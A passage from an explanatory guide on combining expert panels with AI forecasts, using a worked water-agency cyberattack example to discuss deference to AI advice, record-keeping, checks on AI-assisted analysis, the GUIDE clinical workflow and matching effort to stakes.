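| H | 40% | 40% | 0 | No change; had already allowed for outages abroad |

For the panel's average, the weight of advice is:

(0.33 − 0.20) / (0.45 − 0.20) = 0.52

That is an ordinary amount of influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, the average weight on the advice was 0.51, and the advice had more influence under time pressure. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed people recommendations from two AI systems at once, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

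The weight measures how far people moved toward the AI's forecast, but not why. Expert E, for example, moved 40% of the way because of something a colleague said.

### Did the experts learn something, or copy?

The spread fell from 12 points to 5, but the agency can't tell from this whether the experts learned something or copied the AI. If all eight had moved 52% of the way to the AI's forecast without thinking about it, the spread would have fallen to 48% of 12 points, or about 5.8, so copying could account for most of the fall. Learning could too, if the experts had all responded sensibly to the same new evidence. The agency therefore shouldn't report the 5 points as the panel's uncertainty.

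The recorded reasons are more informative. A, B and E each name a fact that someone else can check. C, D and G mention only the AI's number, and F mentions only the other experts. If the chair uses the revised estimates from A, B and E and the first estimates from C, D, F and G, the average is 26.5%, which is below the agency's 30% threshold. The panel's revised average is above it.

People can invent reasons, so the chair also asks what each expert's estimate would be if half of the outages abroad had lasted less than 24 hours. The AI's calculation would then give about 24%. A and B lower their estimates to 14% and 18%, as they should if the count changed their minds. C, D and G leave theirs unchanged, which suggests that their revised estimates do not depend on the evidence behind the AI's forecast.

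A third check takes place during training. The organiser gives the experts practice questions to which only the organiser knows the answers, and shows them an accurate AI forecast on some and a poor one on others. An expert who moves halfway towards both kinds of forecast can't tell good advice from bad. This is the only check of the three that compares the experts' revisions with the correct answers, but it works only if the practice questions resemble the real one.

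The chair should also compare each expert's first and second ranges, because AI advice can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice reduced the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points but raised confidence by 46 points. When people had an incentive to be accurate, confidence still rose by about 36 points. If an expert narrows their range but can't name a new fact, the chair should ask why.

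Copying can be sensible, because C may know little about cyberattacks and rightly think the AI's forecast is better than 12%. But if four experts defer to the AI for that reason, they add nothing to its forecast. A reader who sees eight experts clustered around 33% will then think the figure has more independent support than it has.

### Three figures and a named owner

The agency's report should give all three figures and say what each one means:

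| Figure | Estimate | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts before they saw the AI's forecast | 20% | The eight experts |
| AI forecast | 45% | The staff who chose and ran the system |
| Experts after they saw it and discussed it | 33% | The panel, with the chair's signature |

The panel publishes 33% as its estimate and reports that the figure would be 26.5% without the four changes for which experts gave no evidence. The chair doesn't contribute an estimate. This follows NRC guidance, which separates the experts who make judgements from the "technical integrators" who combine them. The lead integrator has to defend the result. The experts must justify their judgements when challenged and be willing to have their names published beside those judgements.

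By that standard, C, D, F and G have to defend their changes or withdraw them. "I think the AI system knows more about this than I do" is an honest defence, but the report should record it as deference to the AI rather than new expert evidence.

Reporting the figures separately also lets the agency see what its decision depends on. Combining the first human average with the AI's forecast gives 30% if the AI gets 40% of the weight, since 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45% = 30%. The agency should therefore order the controls only if the AI's forecast deserves at least that much weight. If the system has been about as accurate as similar panels on related questions, its forecast deserves about half the weight. If it has no relevant record, the case for the controls is much weaker than "33%, with close agreement among eight experts" would suggest.

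### What to record

The log should let an outsider reconstruct what each person and each AI tool contributed. For the water panel, it would contain:

- the exact question, the 30% threshold and the date the agency set each of them
- the name and version of every model, with its settings, full prompts and date of use
- saved copies of the sources, and a list of those that the tools could not open
- every run of the AI forecasting system, including any that the staff did not use
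- each expert's first estimate, range and reasons, with the time of entry and any earlier use of a chatbot
- what the experts saw between their two estimates, and in what order
- every change to an estimate or to the evidence file, with who made it and why
- the name of the person who approved the published figure.

Because the log contains all the AI system's inputs, staff can change one input and rerun the system, as in *Scalable Delphi*. In the example, they could remove the information about the outages abroad and see how far the forecast falls from 45%.

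After the two years, the agency scores all three forecasts. If the attack happened, the Brier scores are 0.64 for the experts' first average, 0.45 for the revised one and 0.30 for the AI. If it didn't, they are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.20. A fair comparison would require the same records from many panels.

A detailed proposal for such records comes from human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people such as control-room operators are to make a mistake. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, worries that a polished AI-written paragraph can hide that no document supports a rating. He proposes dividing the analysis into small steps, each with a "contract" that lists the information the AI must have before it starts, the sources it may use, what it must produce, what should make it stop,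 and what a reviewer must decide before the result counts.

In his example, the operators of a nuclear plant must recognise that a tube in a steam generator has ruptured and choose the right response. The AI can't rate how reliably they would carry out the response until it has the plant's written procedure and information about its controls. If the procedure is missing, the AI has to report the gap, even if it could write something plausible from general knowledge of reactors.

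Every claim also has a status: unsupported, source present, analyst judgement required, accepted, rejected or not applicable. An elicitation could use the same labels. The count of 26 outages would be "source present" until the specialist had checked how long each one lasted. F's remark about control software would be "unsupported" until F supplied a document or the chair recorded it as F's own judgement.

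Hildebrandt also suggests testing each new version of a prompt on cases where an essential document is missing and the tool should say so. This is a good idea for any organiser, because a tool that works well with complete evidence may still invent what is missing. But his paper is a proposal with no test results. Its main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that software can check whether someone has filled in the evidence field but not whether the evidence is good enough, so a complete form can create false confidence.

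### How tested and working arrangements compare

The closest tested workflow comes from medicine. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for updating clinical guidelines. Pairs of AI agents search for studies, screen them and extract their data, and a person decides when the two agents disagree. Experts also set the scope, can overrule the ratings of evidence quality and decide the final recommendation.

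Two specialists used GUIDE to update a recommendation on lenses for cataract surgery in 192 minutes, 65 of which involved the experts. A team without AI took 23 days, but that is calendar time, so comparing it with 192 minutes of working time exaggerates the saving. The human team spent 138 hours screening studies, extracting data and rating the evidence, and an eight-member committee then took three days to draft the recommendation.

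The saving also came partly from consulting fewer people. Instead of the committee, GUIDE used the two specialists and a group of AI agents that played a chair, eye doctors, a health-service commissioner and a patient, among others. A regulator could defend using AI to screen a thousand abstracts much more easily than using it in place of a patient.

Fifteen outside experts rated the two recommendations without knowing where they came from. The GUIDE version scored 3.73 out of 5 and the human version 3.87. The difference was not significant, but 15 raters are too few to establish that the two are equally good.

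Lin and colleagues also ran a single AI agent without the experts on 12 earlier guideline questions. Agreement with the official ratings of how certain the evidence was fell from 86% to 69%. The experts probably account for some of the difference, but the test also removed the second agent and the software that compared the two, so it can't show how much.

The most useful result for an organiser is that the checking software did not catch omissions. With the experts involved, only 2% of the extracted data on those questions was wrong, but every error was a missing number. The software alerted a person only to mismatches, so nobody saw these errors. On 20 questions from other medical specialties, omissions rose to 19%. This is why the specialist in the water example does her own search as well as reviewing what the AI tools flag.

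A small elicitation without AI is a useful precedent for the order of events. In *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024), eight experts discussed how to estimate the time nuclear operators need for a task and the time they have. Six of them met online for two and a half hours. Each had four or five minutes per question to speak without interruption, and could change their answers at the end. A week later, the organisers sent them a written record to correct.

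The other two experts contributed by email because they were hard to schedule and the organisers feared that such prominent figures would sway the rest. An AI system with a reputation for accuracy could sway a panel in the same way.

Commercial practice is harder to assess. Good Judgment promises to keep people in the loop for client work, but it also uses AI in writing reports, so the person in the loop could be a forecaster who makes an independent estimate or an editor who approves a finished report. A client should ask which role the person has, and whether the firm keeps a record of the forecasts its people made before they saw the AI's.

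### Matching the effort to the stakes

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, observe that most practitioners aim for best practice but have to balance it against practical constraints. The water panel would take about 116 hours of people's time, by a rough estimate:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Eight experts, at eight hours each for training, reading, two estimates, the discussion and corrections to the record | 64 |
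| Defining the event and the costs of error | 6 |
| Checking the evidence file | 12 |
| Preparing and running the panel, and asking about changes | 20 |
| Independent review | 6 |
| Completing the log and the report | 8 |

At $200 an hour, the panel's time costs about $23,000. If the true chance of an attack is 20% and the agency orders the controls anyway, the mistake costs $2 million on average. If the true chance is 45% and the agency doesn't order them, the mistake costs $3 million on average. The panel is therefore worth its cost if it has a little more than a 1% chance of preventing such a mistake. If the sums at stake were a thousand times smaller, the panel would cost more than either mistake.

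Suppose the agency also publishes 60 automated forecasts a day on a dashboard, such as the chance that each reservoir will fall below a set level within a month. Nobody has time to review every one, but people should still choose the questions, approve the system before launch and set the rules for switching it off. Software can alert staff when a forecast jumps, when two models give conflicting forecasts or when a data source fails. Staff should also check a random sample, which would take two and a half hours a week for ten forecasts at 15 minutes each.

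Olavson warns against treating a high-stakes, long-range forecast as a black-box service. For data-centre capacity, his team might compare separate forecasts based on revenue, past computing and storage use, and past power use. A regulator preparing a risk assessment could likewise ask for AI forecasts that start from different causes of failure, and have the panel explain why the forecasts differ.

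The effort should also depend on the subject. NRC bases it on how much the issue matters for safety, how many technical fields it involves and how strongly specialists disagree. The options run from individual interviews and remote meetings to three or more in-person workshops, with reviewers who follow the whole project. For earthquake studies, NRC describes four levels of increasing complexity and cost. A larger effort is not always better, because a large panel becomes hard to manage and experts can receive more information than they can use. AI makes this information overload worse, since a tool can expand a 15-page evidence file to 300 pages with almost no effort.

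Some questions can never be resolved. *Expert opinion in risk analysis* describes a major study of nuclear reactor risk that relied on experts because some of the events were too rare or too severe to settle by experiment or observation. No later score will correct a mistake on such a question, so the organiser should put more resources into reviewers and related calibration questions. The AI is most useful here for finding evidence and criticising the experts' reasons. Its own estimate can appear in the report but should stay out of the panel's figure unless the AI has a good record on closely related questions. The agency should set a date to reconsider the estimate, in place of a resolution date, and list the findings that would change it.

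A lighter arrangement is defensible if a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse, or if the question will resolve soon and the AI system has a good record on similar ones. It is also defensible if every plausible forecast leads to the same decision. If the agency's threshold had been 5%, the averages of 20%, 33% and 45% would all have been high enough to justify the controls, and the agency could have skipped the discussion and the second round.

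For a minor decision, three experts could each spend two hours on a private estimate, and a staff member could combine their average with the AI's forecast using a weight fixed in advance. Checking and record-keeping would take another four hours, bringing the total to ten hours, or about $2,000.

Even this is more careful than informally asking a colleague, which is often the alternative. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Procedure for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* reports that NRC's programmes for judging the risk of events at working reactors used to seek experts' opinions informally, and it gives them a short procedure to use instead. Coles and colleagues had no money for full training, a trial run or independent review, but still found that a little structure helped at very little extra cost. They were collecting advice rather than probabilities, though, so an organiser who needs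 a number should keep at least a short practice session.
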